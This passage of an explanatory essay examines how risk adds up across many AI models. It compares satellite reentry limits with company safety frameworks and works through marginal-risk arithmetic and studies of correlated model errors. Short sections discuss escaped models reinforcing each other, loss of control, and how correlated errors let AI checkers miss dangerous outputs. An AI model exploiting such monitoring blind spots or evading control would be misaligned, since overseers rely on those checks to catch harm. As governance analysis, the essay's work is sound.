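The standard comes closest to meeting the last condition. Each person's share of the risk is so small that even a slight benefit outweighs it, and many people who never buy satellite internet still rely on satellites for navigation and weather forecasts. The geography is also less unequal for satellites than for rocket stages. Among reentries that Pardini and Anselmo could time to within a minute, spacecraft came down about twice as often per square kilometre between 30 and 60 degrees north, the latitudes of most of Europe and the United States, as in the tropics, while rocket stages came down at similar rates in both regions. Most of the spacecraft in this group were Starlink satellites.

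These benefits don't compensate the rare person injured by debris. That person would have to bring a claim against the operator or rely on their own government to seek payment under the Liability Convention.

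## Do current AI release rules count the other models?

Frontier AI developers do consider other models when deciding on a release, but mostly as a reason to accept more risk. Under a risk budget, the limit for each model would fall as the number of models grew. Several company policies have the opposite effect, because they let a company relax its protections if a rival has already released a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic has gone furthest towards assessing total risk, since it now reports every three to six months on all its public models together. But none of the rules described here, including Anthropic's, limits total risk.

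### What each company judges

AI companies set out their release rules in documents called safety frameworks. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies separately to each frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to each major change to an existing one, such as letting customers retrain it. OpenAI tests each model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. At the "Critical" level, it needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI counts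 harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because they can reuse those from earlier deployments. Even with these safeguards, each deployment leaves some risk. OpenAI's framework requires an assessment of the remaining risk for each deployment but has no step for adding up these risks across deployments.

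A limit on a single model can still be demanding. In August 2026, OpenAI thought that an unreleased system called Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also told reporters that month that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds. In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

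Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also based on models' capability levels. The September 2025 version, which Williams and colleagues quote, lets Google adjust its security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

Meta's February 2025 framework included a comparison with other models in its risk threshold. A model reached the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This test works for the first dangerous model but can fail for later ones. Suppose two companies have each released a model that could guide someone through the same attack. The attack could still happen if either model were removed, so neither meets the threshold, even though the attack could not happen if both were removed. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applied the test.

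They describe a similar problem in liability law. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm the owners caused together.

| Framework | What the company judges | How rivals' models can affect the decision |
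|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | One new or changed deployment | It may lower safeguards if a rival's are weaker |
| Google, 2025 | The capability level of a model | It may lower security if similar public models have less |
| Meta, 2025 | Whether one model is essential to a catastrophe | A model that others could replace does not meet the threshold |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Capability levels, and all public models together in periodic reports | It must explain any reliance on the comparison if industry-wide risk is high |

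The frameworks have wider weaknesses. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, gave twelve of them scores between 8 and 34 per cent. These scores cover risk management in general, so they don't measure how well a company counts other models.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) found that rules were missing for accepting a system's overall risk, which combines different kinds of risk such as biological misuse and cyberattacks. Suppose a model has three kinds of risk, each with an independent 0.1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe. A company that judges each kind separately would miss that the model's overall risk is about 0.3 per cent a year. A rule for overall risk would fix this, but it would cover only one system. It would not cover the total risk of about 3 per cent a year if the company released ten such models with independent risks.

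### What the laws count

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, name three laws that build on the companies' frameworks: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A voluntary code of practice spells out what the EU law requires of general-purpose models.

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under the Californian law and the EU code. Under this framework, the company decides whether to accept the risk of each model. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy that model without further protections. If the risk is acceptable, the company records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. The growth of other models could be one of those conditions, but the document doesn't list it.

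The harms that OpenAI covers in this document include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident. This kind of definition excludes harm that builds up through many smaller incidents. If AI models contributed to 1,000 separate incidents that killed ten people each, 10,000 people would die without any incident reaching the threshold.

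It makes sense to single out large incidents, since a disaster that kills thousands at once may be much harder to recover from than the same number of deaths spread over years. But HSE's limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths also sets a maximum frequency for a whole site. OpenAI's definition refers only to "foreseeable and material" risks, so it gives no frequency that could be divided among several models.

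The EU code leaves open whether a company may use its rivals' models as a baseline. According to Williams and colleagues, the code seems to allow this for security measures, such as protection against theft, when the comparison is with openly available models. They find it less clear whether the code allows this for safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

The rules require developers to report some of the information needed to calculate total risk. SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the EU code requires safety and security reports. Williams and Freund think both sets of reports cover broadly the same information as Anthropic's periodic reports. The FCC receives reports on satellites twice a year but still needs a way to combine the risks and a limit to compare the total with. A regulator that received comparable reports from every AI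 developer would need both too.

### How a moving baseline hides the total

Companies often assess marginal risk because it is easier to estimate than absolute risk. For example, they can test whether a new model helps a novice more than a search engine or an older model does.

Whether a rule counts the other models depends on its baseline. Williams and colleagues list four possible baselines: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) is about this choice. A baseline of competitors' current models changes with every release, unlike one fixed at an earlier date, such as the models available in 2023.

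Suppose some kind of attack had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year before any AI model existed. Ten models then come out one after another, and each raises the chance by 0.1 percentage points. Each developer finds it acceptable to add 0.1 points to the existing risk.

| Release | Yearly chance of an attack afterwards | Increase over the world just before this release | Increase over the world before AI |
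|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 2nd | 1.2% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 5th | 1.5% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 6th | 1.6% | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 10th | 2.0% | 0.1 points | 1.0 points |

With the moving baseline, all ten releases pass, and so would the next hundred. By the tenth, the yearly chance of an attack has doubled. At that level, the chance of at least one attack in a decade would be about 18 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent before AI. A rule that allowed a total increase of 0.5 percentage points above the pre-AI level would have stopped the sixth release.

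The total climbs faster if developers express the acceptable addition as a share of the current risk. If each release may raise the risk by a tenth, the yearly chance after ten releases is

1% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6%.

The first release adds 0.1 points and the tenth adds 0.24, because every release increases the amount that the next one may add.

Errors can also accumulate. If each developer believes that its model adds 0.1 percentage points when the true figure is 0.2, the yearly chance after ten releases is 3 per cent, while the developers' figures add up to 2 per cent. Random errors would partly cancel out, but Williams and colleagues expect competitive pressure to bias developers towards underestimating the danger.

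A fixed baseline doesn't reveal the total by itself. Suppose a regulator compares each of the ten models, on its own, with the world before AI. Each adds 0.1 points, so all ten pass again. The comparison has to include all the released models at once:

total increase = risk with all released models − risk with none of them.

OpenAI's rules use both a fixed baseline and one that changes as other companies release models. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. That threshold doesn't loosen when rivals release similar models, though it still applies to each model alone, as the reentry limit does to each satellite. But when OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, its advisory group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models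 that have crossed the same threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in June 2025 that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep", and suggested that shared industry practices might help. Williams and colleagues call a similar process a "boiling frog" dynamic. Each company may be right that its own contribution is small, but the total risk can still rise unnoticed if nobody monitors it.

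They found that at least six companies refer to competitors' models in their frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. OpenAI has a section on the subject, and Microsoft mentions models whose weights anyone can currently download. Amazon refers only to help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", which may or may not include rival models.

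The count also describes what companies' rules permit, which may differ from what the companies have done. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The danger that total risk will climb through many small exceptions is therefore mostly a prediction from the rules, but the rules do make such exceptions easy to justify. OpenAI's framework permits weaker safeguards if they would not "meaningfully" increase overall risk, and an earlier version of Anthropic's policy referred to a "small" increase. Neither document defines its term with a number, so nobody can check when several such increases have added up to a large one.

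Regulators in other fields also compare new systems with existing ones. European transport regulators use the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. But a new train usually replaces an old one, so total risk does not rise if each train is at least as safe as its predecessor. A new AI model is often used alongside its competitors, so its risk can add to theirs. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more people.

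### The case for comparing with rivals

The companies have a serious argument. Suppose a rival releases a model without protections, and this raises the yearly chance of an attack from 1 to 2 per cent. A second company has an equally capable model with strong safeguards. If every attacker can use the rival's model, those safeguards may prevent almost no attacks, but they still cost money and sometimes block legitimate users. The second company could reasonably ask whether the same effort would save more lives elsewhere.

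Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies this reasoning to the whole industry. The company says its earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. It says that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace for AI and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe.

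If several companies can each cause a catastrophe, one company's restraint can't make the total risk low. The argument's other claim, that a pause would make the world less safe, is more speculative. It assumes that by staying at the frontier, the company reduces the risk from other developers by more than it adds through its own models and the pressure it puts on rivals to hurry. Companies also have a commercial interest in believing this. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes, in which rivals race ahead without strong protections, has not yet arisen. Williams and Freund of GovAI largely accept the argument but think a company that holds this view should push harder for regulation.

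OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it rigorously confirms that the rival has released a highly capable model without comparable protections. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and share evidence of this.

These conditions could prevent a careless response, but the company may not be able to verify that they are met. It first has to know whether the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, and public test results may be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare. Developers struggle to determine this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections while still unsure whether the model required them.

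The company then has to judge the rival's protections, some of which may not be visible to outsiders. If it overlooks them, it will underestimate how careful the rival is and may weaken its own safeguards for no reason. Even if the company gets all this right, the argument that attackers would switch to the rival's model holds only under conditions that Williams and colleagues consider doubtful.

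The promise to stay more protective than the rival gives limited reassurance. Suppose several companies each block 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and a newcomer with an equally capable model blocks only 50 per cent. Each of the others could drop to 51 per cent and still be more protective than the newcomer. The share of dangerous requests getting through their safeguards would rise from 5 to 49 per cent, almost tenfold. In Williams and colleagues' terms, the least responsible company would set the standard for the industry. OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk should rule out such a drop, but OpenAI itself judges what counts as a meaningful increase.

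Comparison with competitors can also raise a developer's standards. Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it is clearly better and costs about the same or less. It has stricter commitments for models that could automate the work of top research teams or greatly speed it up. If Anthropic alone had such a model and a clear lead, it would delay development until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. If all its competitors with such models could make that argument, it would delay until it matched their overall level of protection.

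These promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and the company warns that it will often know too little to tell whether the promises apply. It thinks the best solution is outside governance of all the relevant developers, with third parties deciding whether each developer's safety argument is good enough.

If the danger depends on everyone's models, no company can control it alone, just as no single satellite operator can control the total risk from reentries. The argument about rivals therefore supports a limit on total risk at least as well as it supports looser limits for each company.

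### Anthropic's reports on all its models

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy came closer than most to an absolute limit. The company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Since October 2024, however, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protections. Many readers took the policy as a promise to pause if necessary, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to think the company was binding itself.

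Anthropic's new policy dropped the implied promise to pause and introduced Risk Reports. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. It also covers models used only internally if they pose certain risks well beyond those of the models in earlier reports. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis without waiting for the next report.

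A report on all models together is harder to evade than the reentry limit, which an owner can meet by splitting one satellite into several. If Anthropic divided one general model into ten specialised ones, all ten would still belong in the same report.

Anthropic must describe the absolute risk that remains from each type of threat after its protections, then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Under these rules, the tenth developer in the example of ten releases could not report only the 0.1 points its model added to the existing risk.

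The report has to cover other companies' models only if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. Anthropic must then describe how its capabilities and protections compare with those of competitors, what part this played in its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk played a major role, the company's board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the report.

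This is the only framework discussed here that calls for a company to judge the industry's total risk. But Anthropic makes that judgement itself, and if it concludes that the total is high, it has to provide more explanation and get more approval but doesn't have to stop. Williams and Freund expect that a report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release would attract far less attention than a pause. They still prefer the new policy on balance, because they think an honest account of the risk is better than a promise the company would probably not keep. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger costly protections or a pause.

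The policy sets no limit on total risk and doesn't require the reports to quantify it. On its website, Anthropic (2026) says the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy requires only reasoning and conclusions. Anthropic could therefore call the risk "low" in successive reports even if the probability had doubled.

The policy also doesn't set out how to combine the models' risks. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models as a group to avoid repetition. For two nearly identical models, the group's risk might be the risk of one, the sum of both or something in between, depending on how people use them. The policy doesn't specify which of these Anthropic should report, and it doesn't require figures for how many people use each model or how often.

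The reports may also omit some threats. They must cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. They do not have to cover cyberattacks, although these are one of the three areas that OpenAI tracks and the one in which Astra reached the Critical level. Anthropic can add other threats.

In most cases, Anthropic can assess its own work without an outside review. It must obtain one only if a report both covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated research and omits important information from its public version, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. METR, an independent evaluator, has reviewed part of one report.

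The largest omission is the sum across companies. Suppose five developers published such reports, and each estimated a 0.5 per cent yearly chance that its own models would cause a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one company's models did so would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵ ≈ 2.5%.

Each developer could honestly report 0.5 per cent, and none of them would have to publish the 2.5 per cent.

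## Does each further model add its full share of risk?

The combined figure of 2.5 per cent for five AI companies assumes that their risks are independent. A similar assumption is reasonable for satellites, because debris from one doesn't make debris from another more or less dangerous. But the risks from AI models can depend on each other. A second model may add almost nothing if it gives an attacker the same help as the first, while an attacker who uses two models with different strengths may achieve more than tests of either model would suggest.

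As long as models do harm only separately, the total probability stays between two limits, however closely their risks are connected:

largest single risk ≤ probability of at least one harmful event ≤ sum of all the risks.

Five companies that each pose a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe could have a combined risk as low as 0.5 per cent, if all of them would cause one in exactly the same circumstances, or as high as 2.5 per cent, if no two of them would. If their models can also do harm in combination, the total can exceed 2.5 per cent.

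### Sums, maximums and combinations

Accidents in ordinary use come closest to a simple sum. Williams and colleagues expect harms such as bad health advice or help with a suicide attempt to increase with the number of users. If a model has u users, and each has a chance h of coming to serious harm in a year, the expected number of accidents from n models is

u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + uₙhₙ.

Suppose two AI assistants have 100 million users each, and each user's yearly chance of serious harm is 1 in 10 million. Together they cause an average of 20 cases of serious harm a year. A third assistant with the same safety record adds ten more if it attracts 100 million people who didn't use AI before, but none if it only takes users from the other two.

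Misuse can follow a different rule, because an attacker may need only one model. Attackers who can choose freely will pick the model that helps them most despite its safeguards. Let m be the number of percentage points by which a model raises an attacker's chance of success. Then

increase in the chance of success = max(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ).

If three models would add 1, 4 and 4 points on their own, an attacker who uses the most helpful one gains 4 points, although the sum is 9. A fourth model worth 4 points adds nothing, and one worth 6 points adds only 2. The most helpful model may not be the most capable, since a weaker model without safeguards may help an attacker more than a stronger one that refuses dangerous requests.

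The economist Hal Varian draws the same distinction in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, between systems whose reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts and those that depend on the least effort anyone makes, the weakest link. Preventing accidents depends mostly on total effort, since each developer's care protects its own users. Preventing misuse is closer to the weakest-link case. If attackers always find the least protected model, extra care by the other developers achieves little, so they have less reason to take it.

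Combinations can be worse than either rule implies. Imagine a harmful project with two steps. Model A gives someone a 50 per cent chance of completing the first step but only a 2 per cent chance of completing the second, and model B has the opposite strengths. Either model alone gives a 1 per cent chance of completing the project:

50% × 2% = 1%.

Someone who uses each model for the step it does best has a 25 per cent chance, more than 12 times the sum of the separate risks.

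In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) provided early experimental evidence that people can misuse models together even when each is safe individually. Combinations produced harmful results at much higher rates than either model alone. They recommended that developers look beyond single models when they test for misuse. Testing every pair would add a lot of work, because ten models form 45 pairs and 100 models form 4,950.

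Few researchers have studied whether AI systems that are safe individually are also safe collectively. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work that connects AI safety with AI ethics, found six papers on this theme, fewer than on any other.

### Would attackers switch to the riskiest model?

A company relies on the maximum rule when it cites a rival's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for relaxing them to leave total misuse risk unchanged, and they doubt all three. The same conditions determine how much risk another poorly guarded model adds.

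| Condition | What it requires | Judgement of Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Attackers know about the rival's risky model | Questionable |
| Low switching costs | They can move to that model with little trouble | Questionable |
| No complementarity | Using both models gives them no extra help | Unlikely |

An attacker may not know which model is the most dangerous and may choose a famous one instead. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but running a model on one's own computer can require equipment and skill that using a commercial chatbot doesn't. An attacker may also already be using the better-guarded model and see no reason to switch.

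A small example shows how much depends on these conditions. Suppose 100 people a year attempt some attack. They have a 4 per cent chance of success with a rival's unguarded model and a 1 per cent chance with a second company's guarded one. If all 100 use the rival's model, an average of four succeed, and the second company's safeguards make no difference. If only half of them switch to it, the expected number of successful attacks is

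50 × 4% + 50 × 1% = 2.5.

If the second company then removes its safeguards, the number rises to four. Its decision adds 1.5 successful attacks a year, even though an equally dangerous model was already available.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an increase in banned users who seemed to be using several models. One influence operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other models that generate video. OpenAI also linked an operation that Anthropic had shut down to the people behind one that OpenAI had stopped the year before.

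Determined groups can evidently move between models, which supports the companies' argument about awareness and switching costs. But the same groups also use models together, which counts against the condition that models don't complement each other. The report doesn't show that combining models achieves more than their separate effects added together. In the cyber operations it covers, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive abilities.

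Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that attackers go straight to the most capable model. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only operation that used its stronger Fable and Mythos classes was a case of illicit distillation, the unauthorised use of a model's outputs to train another model. The stronger models may have been too new, too expensive or too well guarded, or their misuse may have gone undetected. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so they are not a representative sample, but they show that people keep misusing weaker models after a company has developed stronger ones.

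The maximum rule therefore probably understates the misuse risk from a second poorly guarded model, but adding the two models' risks overstates it if many attackers would have used the first model anyway.

### How much does one more developer add?

Disagreements about marginal risk are often about which of these rules applies. Krueger, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *The Real AI*, criticised the concept of marginal risk in a blog post. Krueger reasoned that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's contribution should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total risk of human extinction is unacceptable, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too. Krueger also warned that small increases add up across companies. If ten companies each add 1 per cent to the risk in a month, the total increase is 10 per cent.

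A commenter replied with a model in which the last developer adds much less. Three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system settles what happens. It has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend, and it then prevents later systems from doing harm. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe. With n developers,

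total risk = 90% × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

| Developers | Chance that at least one builds the system | Total risk | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |
| 4 | 99.84% | 89.86% | 0.58 points |

The third developer adds about a thirtieth of the total, far less than the third that Krueger's first estimate would imply.

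Both calculations are correct under their own assumptions. Krueger's addition works when each risk is small and the risks don't overlap much. Ten independent risks of 1 per cent give a combined chance of 9.6 per cent, close to the 10 per cent that addition gives. The commenter's result depends mainly on the 80 per cent figure. When somebody will almost certainly build the dangerous system anyway, one more developer adds little to the chance that it gets built. If each developer had a 1 per cent chance of building it, the third would add 0.88 percentage points of risk, almost as much as the 0.9 points from the first.

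The commenter also assumes that an aligned system protects the world from all later ones. Without that protection, each developer would separately have a 72 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total for three developers would be

1 − 0.28³ ≈ 97.8%,

and the third would add 5.6 points, about twice as much as before.

Krueger accepted that the original estimate was too simple and pointed out that developers' risks are also correlated because they use similar technology. Both effects make one developer's contribution smaller. But an extra developer also intensifies competition, which may lead all the others to take more risks. The commenter's model leaves this out because it keeps each developer's chances fixed.

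Even in the commenter's model, a small marginal risk is not reassuring. Each of the three developers could truthfully claim that stopping alone would reduce the risk by only 2.88 points. Those reductions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total, but if all three developers stopped, the risk would fall by the full 89.28 points. Each developer adds little because the risk from the other two is already so high. A rule based only on marginal risk would be most permissive in such cases.

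### When models fail together

A common-cause failure, in which one shared fault makes many units fail at once, changes the total in another way. For example, 100 models might each have a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a serious failure.

| | Failures are independent | All models fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.0% | 0.01% |
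| Chance of two or more failures | 0.005% | 0.01% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 0.01% |

The average number of failures doesn't change, as in the earlier example of 1,000 units with a shared fault, but the worst realistic outcome rises from one or two failures to 100. Even if the shared fault accounts for only a tenth of each model's risk, there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that all 100 models fail at once.

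Correlation can make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on the harm. If a single failure would destroy civilisation, correlation reduces the danger, because the chance of at least one failure falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. If people could normally recover by switching to a model that still works, correlation increases the danger, because no working model would be left. Suppose one failure does 1 unit of damage, and damage grows with the square of the number of models that fail together, so ten failures do 100 units. The average yearly damage would then be about 0.01 units with independent failures and 1 unit with a shared fault. A limit based on expected failures would not reflect this hundredfold difference.

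*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from several models failing together. Using more models protects against the failure of any one only if the models have different faults. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that they do. Models from different companies have similar architectures, learn from overlapping data, such as the web archive Common Crawl, and go through similar training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that models may share vulnerabilities even if different developers built them.

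### Evidence that models share errors

Several research groups have measured how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but the more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

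Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key would get many good models marked wrong for the same answer, so random choice is a weak baseline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a better one by comparing models with people. It examined forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means uncorrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

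Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for what such correlation does to a group. If each of N models has errors with variance σ² (a measure of how widely they scatter), and the average correlation between models is ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the number of models grows, but the second does not depend on N, so the variance cannot fall below it. Averaging three equally accurate forecasters reduces the variance by only 15 per cent if their correlation is 0.77, compared with 53 per cent if it is 0.2, which is typical of people.

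Ross and colleagues tested the idea by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. They measured the part of each model's decisions not explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The variance of that part was 0.021 for a single model, and the floor was 0.010. By the formula, ten models would bring the variance down to about 0.011, and another 90 would reduce it by only 0.001. More capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Seven models form only 21 pairs, so this is weaker evidence about companies than Kim and colleagues' comparison of hundreds of models.

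The researchers also simulated markets in which AI models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As the share of AI traders grew, prices moved closer to the asset's true value. But when all the AI traders read the same false claim that the asset was overvalued, adding more of them made prices less accurate, and the average error reached five to seven times the baseline. The AI traders' similar behaviour therefore helped only when the information they shared was right. Each market used AI traders from only one model family, so these results show more about copies of a model than about rival models.

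The most direct test of independent failure comes from computer programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defence program. This time, AI agents running models from several companies wrote the programs, and the researchers ran the 48 that passed an initial screening on a million test cases each. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 115 times, but this happened 429 times. Many programs contained the same geometric mistake, and some pairs of programs written by different companies' agents failed on exactly the same cases.

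The programs that people wrote in 1986 also failed together far more often than chance would predict, so common failures are not peculiar to AI. Some of the AI agents' shared errors came from ambiguous instructions, which would mislead any programmer. Still, when the researchers took the majority answer from three different programs, average failures fell from 387 per million cases to 131, about a threefold improvement. Independent failures would have brought the average below one, so correlation removed most of the theoretical benefit.

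Models also share errors that affect security. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that different models left the same kinds of security weakness in their code. Some of these became more common over successive rounds, partly because the AI reviewers grew overconfident. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on the outputs of the same "teacher" model share more weaknesses.

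Correlated errors can also undermine safeguards, because developers increasingly use AI models to check other models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 per cent of cases, and a second model that checks its answers misses 5 per cent of the dangerous ones. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous answer gets through in 0.05 per cent of cases. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes and misses half of the first model's dangerous answers, the figure is 0.5 per cent, ten times as high.

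Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether it is bad for every employer or lender to use the same algorithm. They argue that the comparison with crop failure in single-crop farming isn't enough to show that it is, and they doubt that sharing an algorithm makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been random. But some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case the models' shared low rankings were correct.

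That argument concerns fairness in decisions about people, and it doesn't show that different models would fail independently in an attack or an emergency. The studies of errors measured quiz answers, forecasts, trades and code, so they don't show that models would fail together in a catastrophe either. They are good evidence against assuming independence, but a regulator can't use them to estimate how strongly rare, severe failures would be correlated.

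Satellites can share faults too, because a design error affects every satellite of the same type. But the satellites fall on different days and in different places, so any casualties would probably come one at a time, and engineers could make corrections after the first discovery, as SpaceX did after the one in Saskatchewan. By contrast, an attacker who finds a weakness that many AI models share can try it on all of them the same day.

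### Which AI risks behave like reentries?

Accidents in everyday use resemble reentries most closely. Each is a separate event and doesn't prevent the next, so the total grows with exposure. Williams and colleagues think structural risks, which arise when AI changes the institutions and incentives around it, might also grow with each deployment of a risky model, though these are much harder to count. For risks like these, a per-unit limit has the same weakness as the reentry standard, unless a new model replaces a more dangerous one.

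Misuse risk adds up differently, because the first capable, poorly guarded model may account for most of the danger and the tenth may add little. Dividing a risk budget equally among ten such models would then be wrong, since the total depends mostly on the worst one. An equal split would also fail if two models that each stayed within their share could do much more harm together than separately.

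Loss of human control over AI systems is the hardest case to classify. Williams and colleagues suggest that if one risky model has a 1 per cent chance of causing it, two such models could double the probability. Several escaped models might also strengthen each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code, which would push the total risk above the sum of the individual risks. Doubling is about right if the two risks are independent. But if the main uncertainty is whether the technology itself is safe, as Krueger suggested, the total risk grows more slowly as models are added.

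Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that current training methods have a serious flaw. If they do, each model has a 50 per cent chance of causing a loss of control, and if they don't, no model causes one. Each model then has a 1 per cent risk, and the total for n models is

2% × (1 − 0.5ⁿ).

Two models have a combined risk of 1.5 per cent. Ten have a combined risk of almost 2 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent if their risks were independent. The total cannot exceed 2 per cent, however many models developers release. Releasing five models instead of ten would hardly reduce the combined risk, but finding and fixing the flaw before the first release would remove it.

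## Should AI exposure be counted in models, users or runs?

The number of satellites that fall to Earth in a year is a good measure of exposure because each satellite falls only once, but the number of AI models is a much poorer one. Developers make many copies of a model, customers may run it billions of times, and an update can change its behavior after release. Two models that a regulator counts once each can differ a thousandfold or more in how many chances they have to cause harm.

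A run means one use of a model, such as a reply in a chat or a job that an AI agent carries out from start to finish. For each model, let N be the number of runs in a year, f the share of runs that fail in a harmful way, and h the average harm per failure. Then

total expected harm = N₁f₁h₁ + N₂f₂h₂ + … + Nₙfₙhₙ.

The sum for reentries is a special case. Each object has a single run, and f × h is its casualty expectation.

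### One popular model and fifty obscure ones
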